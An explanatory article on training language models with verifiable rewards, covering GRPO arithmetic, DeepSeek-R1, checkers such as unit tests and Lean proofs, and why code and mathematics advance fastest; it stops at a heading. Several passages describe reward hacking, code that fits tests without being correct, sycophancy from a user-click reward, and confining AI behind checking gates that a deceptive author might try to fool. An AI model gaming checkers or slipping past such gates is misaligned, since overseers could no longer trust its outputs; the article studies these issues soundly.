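# Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and why AI advances fastest in code and mathematics

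## Checkable tasks and the two uses made of them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of training an AI model in which a computer program marks the model's work. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. The program returns a verdict, usually pass or fail, and training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts that pass. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for one stage in the training of a family of open language models, but the idea is older. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use it with real success, and the rest of the industry soon followed. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

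A checker, or verifier, is a program that returns such a verdict without human judgement. Programmers and mathematicians used checkers to decide whether to accept a piece of work long before language models existed. Some proposals for making powerful AI safe would use checkers the same way, letting an AI's output reach people only after a checker had passed it.

### From predicting text to earning a reward

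A language model begins as a predictor of text. Software splits a very large collection of documents into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. If $s_1, \dots, s_k$ are the tokens of a text $s$, the model's probability for the whole text is the product

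$$p(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}),$$

and training minimises the average of $-\log p(s)$ over the collection. This stage is pre-training, and its product is a base model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians with the same title as Lambert's book, trace a model's command of language, its factual knowledge and its ability to reason back to this stage. But a base model only continues text. After an exam question it may produce an answer, or four more exam questions.

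Developers therefore usually go on to supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect good responses to many prompts and train the model to imitate them. Good responses are expensive to write, as Liu and colleagues point out, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single correct response to imitate. How well the model performs also depends on the quality of the examples it imitates.

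Reinforcement learning does not use the examples. In the general theory, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and learns to act in the way that collects the most reward. For a language model, the prompt $x$ is the situation, the response $y$ is the action, and a number $r(x, y)$ is the reward. The model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training shifts probability towards the responses with high scores. The aim is to maximize the expected value of $r(x, y)$.

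OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, a post from spring 2025, gives the same order of stages for ChatGPT: base model, supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which separate copies of the model go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for mathematics, coding and other domains before a last stage merges them. The theory does not specify where the number $r$ comes from in any of these versions.

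### A score from people and a score from a program

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the number goes back to human preferences. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Liu and colleagues give a real pair, from a question about who is president of South Africa. One model had answered "Jacob Zuma". Another had named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, and the rater preferred that answer. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, itself usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The standard assumption is that the probability of a rater preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

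$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores should each be chosen half the time, and a response that leads by 2 points should be chosen about 88% of the time. Adding 100 to every score would not change these percentages, and no score on the scale means "correct".

A score of this kind can cover anything people have preferences about, such as how clearly a paragraph explains opportunity cost (Lambert's example). But the reward model only predicts preferences, and training will find responses that it overrates, so RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Even direct feedback from users can mislead. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to the company's own account, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the new reward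 weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user, in check.

RLVR keeps the rest of the procedure and puts a checker where the reward model was. The reward in *Tülu 3* is

$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the response is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha$ set to 10. Lambert and colleagues applied it to 29,946 prompts. About half were mathematics problems, 7,473 at grade-school level and 7,500 from competitions, and the other half were instructions with a constraint that a program can test.

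Developers often train the same model on both kinds of score. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used checkers for mathematics, code and logic. It avoided learned reward models for these tasks because in large-scale training they had proved vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. General requests had no checker, so the company trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, with another DeepSeek model judging which response in each pair was better. It used the preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because it had found that longer exposure to them could lead to reward hacking.

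### Three checkers and their verdicts

The simplest checker compares a final answer with a stored one. In Lambert's example, a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. It writes out its working and puts the result in a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting. A few lines of code extract the number from the box and compare it with the stored answer, 77.

A pass shows only that the two numbers agree. A response that counted 1 and 9 as primes and forgot 3 and 7 would also arrive at 77 and earn the full reward. Harder problems leave room for subtler shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), on the evaluation of models with science problems, lists several, including searching numerically for a value that fits and extrapolating a pattern from small cases without proof. An engineer who needs the number may not care how the model found it, but in a mathematical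 proof the derivation is the result that matters. As *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) points out, there is often no final number to compare.

Code needs a different checker, because many programs can correctly solve the same problem. The usual checker is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. In Lambert's example, the task is to write a function `fib(n)` that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The tests check that `fib(0)` is 0, `fib(1)` is 1 and `fib(10)` is 55. If all three pass, the reward is 1. Some training set-ups give partial credit for passing some of the tests.

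Passing these tests shows only that the function is correct on three inputs. A function that returned 0, 1 and 55 for those inputs and nonsense for all others would also pass. The solution Lambert gives is correct and also passes, but it is slow because it computes each number by calling itself twice. For `fib(100)` it would need about $10^{21}$ calls, which would take tens of thousands of years at a billion calls a second. More tests can reveal more bugs, but as the programming tutorial *Tic-tac-toe meets Lean 4* points out, they cannot guarantee that there are none unless they cover every possible input.

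A formal proof does cover every input. The author writes it in a language such as Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A statement in Lean fixes what counts as evidence for it, as Lean's introductory book explains, and for a false statement nobody can construct such evidence. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation of a proof-checking service, uses this small example:

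```
theorem add_comm (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that $a + b = b + a$ for all natural numbers $a$ and $b$. The part after it is the proof, which here is a citation of a result from Lean's library. A unit test could try a million pairs of numbers and still leave infinitely many untried.

The same technique works for software. The statement then describes what the program must do and is called the specification. If the kernel accepts the proof, the program meets the specification, but the specification may not capture what anyone wanted. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives the example of a function called `inc` that is meant to add 1 to a number, but whose only specification is that it takes an integer and returns an integer. A version that subtracts 1 also meets this specification,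 so it is formally correct.

A proof can give a strong guarantee, but only about the properties and code it covers. Lean (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original data. A "compressor" that left its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so other properties need their own theorems. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent ran the library more than 105 million times on generated inputs, looking for crashes and memory errors. It found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code, but it did find two faults that the proofs did not cover. One was in the reader for archive files, for which nobody had written a proof, and the other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software on which every Lean program depends.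 Checking tools can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault outside the kernel, since repaired, that made a bogus proof look valid in the editor.

### Training a model and releasing its output

When a checker is used in training, the model makes many attempts (an attempt is one complete try at a task, including the reasoning), and an algorithm uses the checker's verdicts to make small changes to the model's parameters. Nobody has to read the proofs or run the programs afterwards. The lasting product is the improved model, which its developer can use for any purpose, including work that no checker could evaluate.

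Confinement here means limiting a powerful AI to work whose outputs a machine checks before anyone uses them. Several safety proposals recommend some form of it. The result of the check determines whether a proof or program goes to the people who asked for it, but doesn't change the model.

Small gates of this kind already exist. The Lean reference manual describes comparator, a tool for cases where a proof's author may be trying to deceive, in which the manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The user writes the theorem in a trusted environment. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, then exports it, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that it proves the theorem the user wrote. According to the manual, the user must still trust several things, including the kernel, the sandbox and their own wording of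 the theorem.

Training and gating require different things from a checker. An occasional wrong pass does little harm in training, where one attempt among thousands moves the parameters only slightly, but if the checker errs in the same way every time, training will reward the error. At a gate, one wrong pass may put a dangerous program into use. Answer matching works well in training but is nearly useless as a gate, because anyone who has the stored answer doesn't need the AI's. Unit tests can judge a program that nobody has written before, but a gate that relied on them would let through code that behaved well on the tested inputs and badly on other inputs. A formal proof comes closest to what confinement requires, provided that someone has written the right specification.

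Despite these differences, both uses favour mathematics and code. *SARL* (2026), a paper on training without stored answers, describes a "bottleneck of verifiability" in RLVR, which depends on tasks with objective answers and automated checkers. Mathematics and code have such tasks, but many other fields lack them. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, drawing on remarks by AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, reports larger and more measurable gains in those two fields than in writing or consulting. The proposals for confinement would restrict a powerful AI to mathematics, formal proof and verified code because a machine can check the output there. The AI would then be working in the fields that offer the most material for training with checkers. Why do both uses of a checker favour these fields, and does the overlap weaken the case for confinement?

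## How a checker's verdict trains a language model

A checker returns one number for each attempt, and training has to turn that number into small changes to billions of parameters. A popular algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares the attempts' scores.

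### One training step

Each training step starts with a small batch of tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, with checkers alone, using 32 questions per batch. A frozen copy of the current model writes a group of attempts at each question (16 for R1-Zero). The attempts differ because the copy picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. The checker marks every attempt, and the algorithm then computes an advantage for each one, which is positive if the attempt did better than its group's average and negative if it did worse. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable. The next step starts from the adjusted model with new questions. R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

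The attempts should come from the current version of the model. Shao and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. In one run, they collected attempts from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on those. In another, they kept collecting new attempts from the model as it changed. The two runs scored about the same early on, but the second scored clearly higher later, when the starting model's attempts no longer resembled what the trained model would write.

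The quantity that all these steps try to increase is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $x$ is a task, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ writes the attempt $y$, and $r(x, y)$ is the checker's verdict. The first term is the expected reward. Nobody can compute it exactly, because the number of possible attempts grows exponentially with their length, so training estimates it from the sampled attempts.

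The second term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was when this stage of training began. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. GRPO estimates the divergence token by token. If $u$ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current model's, the estimate is $u - \log u - 1$. This is 0 when the two probabilities are equal, about 0.31 when the current model's is half the reference model's, and about 0.19 when it is double.

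Liu and colleagues explain that RLHF needs this penalty to keep the model from exploiting the learned reward model. This is less of a concern with a checker, though models can exploit checkers too. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) describe the penalty as optional in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They write that all versions of RLVR maximise expected reward but differ in how they stabilise training.

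### Comparing attempts at the same task

Suppose a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0. If training used these numbers directly, every pass would get the same push, however easy the task, and a fail would get no push at all. GRPO measures each reward against the group instead. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

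If a model makes 8 attempts at one problem and 2 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary, is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The two pushes up and the six pushes down sum to zero.

If only 1 of the 8 had been correct, it would have got an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38 each. With 7 correct, each pass would have got +0.38 and the single failure −2.65. The rarer outcome always gets the advantage further from zero. When a fraction $p$ of the group passes, a pass gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a fail gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The size of the reward cancels out, so a reward of 10 for a pass, as in Tülu 3, would give the same advantages as a reward of 1.

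Some versions don't divide by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, first presents the advantage as the reward minus the group average. The choice affects how much each task counts. With the division, the absolute values of the advantages in a group of 8 add up to 5.3 for a task with 1 pass and 8 for a task with 4 passes, so the first task counts about two thirds as much as the second. Without it, the totals are 1.75 and 4, so the first counts less than half as much. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives relatively more weight to tasks that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) presents GRPO and two of its later variants as three different operations on this standard deviation.

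Before GRPO, the usual algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a second network, the value model. The value model reads a partly written attempt and predicts the reward still to come. It is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes up a lot of memory. Predicting the reward is also hard when it arrives only at the end. DeepSeek adds that long chains of reasoning make prediction even harder, because the model being trained may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the beginning. GRPO uses the group's average as its baseline, so it doesn't need a value model.

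GRPO's main advantages over PPO are that it uses fewer computing resources and needs less tuning, not that it trains a better model. DeepSeek compared the two on MATH, a set of competition problems. PPO did considerably worse with one of its settings at the default value, but came close to GRPO once DeepSeek tuned that setting.

### From an advantage to new probabilities

When the checker gives one verdict per attempt, every token in the attempt gets the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training makes the mistake more likely along with everything else in the attempt. Training also makes good steps less likely when the model reasons well but slips in the last line. The method relies on averaging, since a step that helps will appear more often in passing attempts than in failing ones, and the difference adds up over thousands of groups.

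Shao and colleagues also tried having a learned model score each step of the reasoning, which worked better than one score at the end. But this method depends on a learned judge, which DeepSeek avoided for R1-Zero.

The size of each change also needs a limit, because a batch of attempts usually serves for several updates. In R1-Zero's case the frozen copy wrote 8,192 attempts at a time, and training split them into 16 portions with one update each. By the last portion, the model had already changed 15 times since the attempts were fresh. So for each token $y_t$ the algorithm tracks the ratio

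$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the frozen copy and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. It then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

averaged over all tokens. The clip function replaces any value outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer end of that range. Say $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the advantage is +1.73. Raising the token's probability increases the objective until the probability has gone up by 20%, and after that there is nothing more to gain. With a negative advantage, the incentive to lower the probability runs out after a 20% cut.

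Developers find the right limit by experiment. For the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which let a token's probability grow elevenfold before the clip took effect. The company reports that a lower value can block learning on many tokens and a higher one may make training unstable.

### Why tasks must be neither too hard nor too easy

If all 8 attempts in a group fail, every reward and the mean are 0, so the formula gives 0 divided by 0. *AgentMath* (2025), a paper on a mathematics model that uses tools, adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage 0. The advantages are also 0 when all 8 attempts pass, so in both cases the checker's verdicts do not change the model.

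If each attempt passes with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one pass and one fail with probability $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. The table gives this probability for groups of 8 (as in the example), 16 (as in R1-Zero), and 64 (as in DeepSeekMath).

| Success rate per attempt | Mixed group, 8 attempts | Mixed group, 16 attempts | Mixed group, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
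| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

At a success rate of 10%, the model can learn something from more than half the groups of 8 attempts, but at 0.1% it can learn from fewer than one in a hundred, and a single pass takes 1,000 attempts on average. R1-Zero's attempts could run to 32,768 tokens each, so that one pass might take some 30 million tokens. Larger groups help with hard tasks but need proportionally more compute. At a 0.1% success rate, going from 8 attempts to 64 multiplies both the chance of a useful group and the compute by about eight.

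The range of useful difficulty also shifts as the model improves. The model may solve a problem one time in ten at the start of training and 99 times in 100 a few thousand steps later, when it learns almost nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need a supply of harder problems.

The same arithmetic rules out starting from nothing. A model with random parameters would write random tokens and practically never produce a correct proof or a working program, so every group would be a group of failures. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training, which included a substantial amount of mathematics and code. DeepSeek explains that this exposure lets the model generate plausible candidate solutions, and that reinforcement learning can then pick out the good ones. At the start of training the model already solved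 15.6% of the problems on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students. On a problem with exactly that success rate, 93% of groups of 16 would contain at least one pass. (An average of 15.6% can of course hide many problems that the model never solves.)

Pre-training also gives the model far more to learn from. It supplies a correction at every token, whereas a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information about an attempt thousands of tokens long. RLVR may make only a compact change to a model that already knows a great deal. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with RLVR, then used it to teach a student, a copy of the base model that they allowed to change only very slightly. The student's adjustment was on average 14,796 times more compressible than the first model's, yet the student kept 84% to 97% of the first model's accuracy. Part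 of that accuracy was already in the base model, so the figures overstate how much of the gain survived, but they still fit the idea of a compact change. Researchers disagree about whether the change adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

### From DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-R1

GRPO was introduced in February 2024 with DeepSeekMath, a model with 7 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues took a model for code, continued its pre-training on a corpus that included 120 billion tokens of mathematical web text, and fine-tuned it on worked solutions. They then applied GRPO, using about 144,000 questions and 64 attempts at each. The rewards came from a learned reward model rather than directly from a checker. The reward model's own training labels depended on whether answers were correct, so correctness affected the language model's training indirectly.

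The reward model also went out of date as the language model changed, a problem that a program comparing two numbers doesn't have. Shao and colleagues experimented with retraining the reward model on new attempts mixed with 10% of the old data.

Reinforcement learning accounted for a modest part of that result. The base model scored 36.2% on MATH. Fine-tuning raised the score to 46.8%, and GRPO then raised it to 51.7%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, GRPO raised the fine-tuned model's score from 82.9% to 88.2%.

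In November 2024, Tülu 3 used the checker's verdict directly as the reward in training. Two months later, DeepSeek-R1 introduced R1-Zero, which combined GRPO with checkers on the 671-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because it hypothesized that examples of human reasoning might limit what the model would try. In a short template, DeepSeek told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for keeping to the format, and DeepSeek placed no other constraints on the reasoning.

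The company describes a pool of reasoning tasks with about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs to fix in real software, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check. The bug-fixing tasks came from issues that users reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task included the faulty code and unit tests that the fix had to pass.

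During training, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single attempt per problem. The first version of the paper, in January 2025, gave the final score as 71%. When DeepSeek had the model answer each problem 16 times and took the most common answer, the score was 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are far above the average for human competitors.

At the same time, R1-Zero's reasoning before each answer grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, in which it checked its steps and tried other approaches. At one point during training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in this reasoning. The reward did not depend on length or rechecking. Both probably increased because attempts that included rechecking passed more often, so GRPO raised the probability of everything in them, including the word "wait".

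Some of the growth in the last fifth of training came from a decision by the developers. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the limit on an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both the length of the responses and the score jumped. The higher limit only made room for longer responses, and training led the model to use it.

Long reasoning also seems to improve accuracy more than many short attempts do. DeepSeek tested the finished R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not write a long chain of reasoning first, on problems from mathematics contests held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens of output. On AIME 2024, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. A model can correct its earlier mistakes within one long attempt, but not across separate ones. The two models differ in many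 other ways, however, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the length of the reasoning.

R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed Chinese and English within one chain of reasoning, and its text was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning:

- It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. The score on AIME after this stage was 59.0%, well below R1-Zero's.
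- Reinforcement learning with checkers came next, with a small extra reward for staying in one language, and took the score to 74.0%.
- Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples followed. Some 600,000 were reasoning examples from the model's own attempts, from which DeepSeek had kept only the correct ones, and the rest covered writing, translation and other general tasks. The score was now 78.1%.
- The final stage mixed checkers with preference scores and ended at 79.8%.

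*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since revised, explains this order. The early stage of reinforcement learning uses only checkers because the model's reasoning is still fragile, and learned preference scores become workable only once that reasoning is solid.

A model can also score high on an old contest because it has seen the problems, since many solutions are on the web. DeepSeek removed test questions from its data but acknowledges that variations of them may remain. R1 still solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, which took place after its training.

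### Agents that act over many steps

R1 answered each question in one go and could not use tools. An agent works in turns. It writes an action, such as a command to run a program, and the environment (the computer or service that it is working with) returns the result. The agent reads the result and acts again. Zhu and colleagues write such an attempt as a sequence

$$\tau = (o_0, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_H, o_H),$$

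in which each $a$ is one of the model's actions, each $o$ is something the environment returned, and $H$ is the number of turns. The checker can wait until the end and judge only the outcome, for example whether the repaired program now passes its tests.

GRPO's formula needs no change for models that call tools. AgentMath and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) both train such models on mathematics problems, giving one reward to each whole sequence and comparing sequences within a group as usual. The update should cover only the tokens that the model wrote, because the tool's output is not sampled from the model.

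Long sequences make learning harder because a single verdict covers every action, and because all attempts at a long task can easily fail. Suppose a model gets each action right 90% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It will finish a 20-action task 12% of the time, and about 65% of groups of 8 attempts will contain at least one pass. For a 50-action task, the success rate falls to 0.5%, and only 4% of groups will contain a pass. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so their success rate may fall less steeply.

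Luck in the environment may also affect an attempt's result. Zhu and colleagues distinguish environments that always respond to the same action in the same way, such as a program running fixed tests, from those that respond partly at random. In the first kind, attempts in a group differ only because of what the model wrote. In a partly random environment, an attempt may fail because a website was down, and GRPO will still make the actions in that attempt less likely. Their mathematical guarantees cover well-behaved random environments, but not live services whose behaviour changes over time.

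DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking the results was slow. Matching an answer takes a moment, but building a large program and running its tests can take many minutes. As a result, R1 improved little on these tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests, it scored 49.2%, against 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. The gap was wider on AIME 2024, where R1 scored 79.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2%. One remedy DeepSeek proposed was to run slow checks in the background while training continued.

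Another way to avoid the problem is to use a faster check. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, which used GRPO with a simple program that compared the model's repair with the one human programmers had made. A model trained this way solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, the best result for a medium-sized model at the time. Comparing the texts takes almost no time, but it gives a low score to a correct repair that looks different from the human one.

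### What developers changed in 2025 and 2026

Many recipes have weakened or dropped the drift penalty. DeepSeekMath used a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.04. R1-Zero used 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so the penalty never held the model near its starting point for long. AgentMath, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains a model on mathematics first and other subjects afterwards, drop the penalty. AgentMath and *Reasoning Curriculum* both explain that they do this to let the model explore. A run of thousands of steps is meant to move the model far from its starting point, and the penalty works against that.

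DAPO, a variant of GRPO, makes several other changes, including one to the clip. A limit of 20% barely constrains a token that already has a probability of 0.9, since no probability can exceed 1, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the push stops. The symmetrical limit therefore holds back mainly rare tokens, some of which may begin an unusual approach that works. DAPO sets the upper and lower limits separately and raises the upper one, a technique called Clip-Higher. AgentMath adopts it on the grounds that such improbable tokens are critical for complex reasoning.

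DAPO also changes how much each token counts. In the original GRPO formula, each attempt has a fixed total weight, split evenly among its tokens. Each token in a wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens is therefore penalized only a tenth as much as each token in a wrong attempt of 1,000, so training only weakly discourages rambling wrong answers. In the version that *Reasoning Curriculum* uses, every token in the group has the same weight. *Reasoning Curriculum* also omits the reward for format, on the grounds that it can hinder exploration, and rewards the model only for correctness.

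The last change deals with the groups that teach nothing. DAPO keeps a group only if at least one attempt is correct and at least one is wrong:

$$0 < \text{number of correct attempts} < G.$$

Every group that goes into an update then carries some signal, but the computer time spent on the discarded attempts is still lost. If the model solved each task in a collection 1% of the time, a developer using groups of 8 attempts would throw away 92% of the groups. Starting with tasks of the right difficulty wastes less computer time, but it requires a large stock of problems that a program can mark.

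## Why code and mathematics give the strongest training signal

Developers who train AI with checkers need a large supply of tasks that a program can mark quickly and reliably. In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei argued in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI to do that task. He calls this verifier's law, and he expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

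### Wei's five conditions

Wei starts with tasks that are much harder to do than to check. A Sudoku puzzle takes a long time to fill in, but checking a finished grid is trivial. By contrast, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people.

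People can make answers easier to check by doing some work in advance. Once somebody has solved a math contest problem and stored the answer, a program can mark any number of attempts at it. Similarly, a good set of test cases lets a program check solutions to a programming problem without anyone reading the code. This preparation takes the same work whether the model makes one attempt or a million.

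Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- **Fast checks:** a verdict takes a few seconds.
- **Many checks at once:** the checker can judge many solutions simultaneously.
- **Low noise:** the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- **Graded quality:** it is easy to rank several solutions to the same problem.

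He thinks they matter because a neural network learns most from many updates that each carry a lot of signal. In the R1-Zero run, DeepSeek collected 5.3 million attempts in 650 rounds of 8,192. If each check took five seconds and all the checks in a round ran at once, checking would take less than an hour in total. If each check were a week-long laboratory experiment, it would take twelve and a half years, even with room to run all 8,192 experiments in a round at once. A laboratory that could run only 100 at a time would need about a thousand years.

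The effect of noise can be worked out too. Suppose a checker wrongly fails a correct attempt with probability $a$ and wrongly passes an incorrect one with probability $b$. If the model's true success rate is $q$, its expected reward is

$$(1-a)\,q + b\,(1-q) = b + (1-a-b)\,q.$$

If a checker accepts a fraction $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $b$ of correct ones, the average reward rises by only $1-a-b$ times any improvement in the model's accuracy. With both error rates at 10%, 80% of the signal remains. With both at 40%, only 20% remains, and training needs roughly 25 times as many attempts to detect the same improvement as it would with a perfect checker, because random fluctuations in an average shrink only with the square root of the number of attempts. This applies only to random errors, since more attempts don't correct a consistent error.

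Graded scores help with tasks that are too hard for the model. If all eight attempts in a group fail and the checker returns only pass or fail, the model learns nothing from them. When the checker also counts the tests each program passed, the model can learn from the difference between a failed program that passed seven out of ten and one that passed two. Wei acknowledges that most benchmarks have no such grades and suggests averaging pass/fail results over many examples. That gives a graded score for the model as a whole, but it adds no signal to a group in which every attempt failed.

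As evidence for his law, Wei notes that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and have so far been solved. But he also points out that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because there are few popular benchmarks on which the law could have failed.

### Six kinds of work compared

Wei does not rate whole fields, so the entries in this table are rough judgements about typical tasks.

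| Kind of work | Objective truth | Fast checks | Many checks at once | Low noise | Graded quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics with stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though bad reasoning can reach the right number | No |
| Unit-tested code | Mostly | Seconds for a function, many minutes for a large program | Yes | Depends on the tests | Partly, by share of tests passed or by running speed |
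| Formal proof | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes, for the theorem as stated | No |
| Computer use, such as ordering goods online | Mostly | Yes, if the software records the outcome | Not on live websites | Mostly | Partly, by steps completed |
| Laboratory biology | Usually | No, often days to months | Limited by equipment and staff | No, results vary between runs | Often, because many results are measurements |
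| Essay writing | No | Minutes for a human reader | Limited by the number of readers | No, readers disagree | Readers can rank essays, but not consistently |

Training requires answers that can be checked quickly as well as a clear right answer. In laboratory biology, a drug either slows the growth of a cell or it doesn't, but finding out can take weeks, which is too slow when training needs several million results. Models train well on contest mathematics and formal proof even though answers are marked only right or wrong, so graded quality seems less important than the other conditions, at least when developers can choose problems of suitable difficulty.

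The essay row could change if a language model read and judged the essays. Andrej Karpathy said in a talk, published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that a council of AI judges might give reasonable results for writing. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that people will attach checklists to their documents on which several models confirm, for instance, that the facts are accurate and the central idea is new. Model judges are fast and can read many essays at once, but using them doesn't settle what makes an essay good. A judge that has learned its standards can also be fooled in the ways that led DeepSeek to avoid learned scores for reasoning tasks. The Decoder mentions rumours in the summer of 2025 that OpenAI had a universal verifier, which would extend this kind of training to every field,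 but nothing concrete had been released when its article appeared in 2026.

### Practising on identical copies

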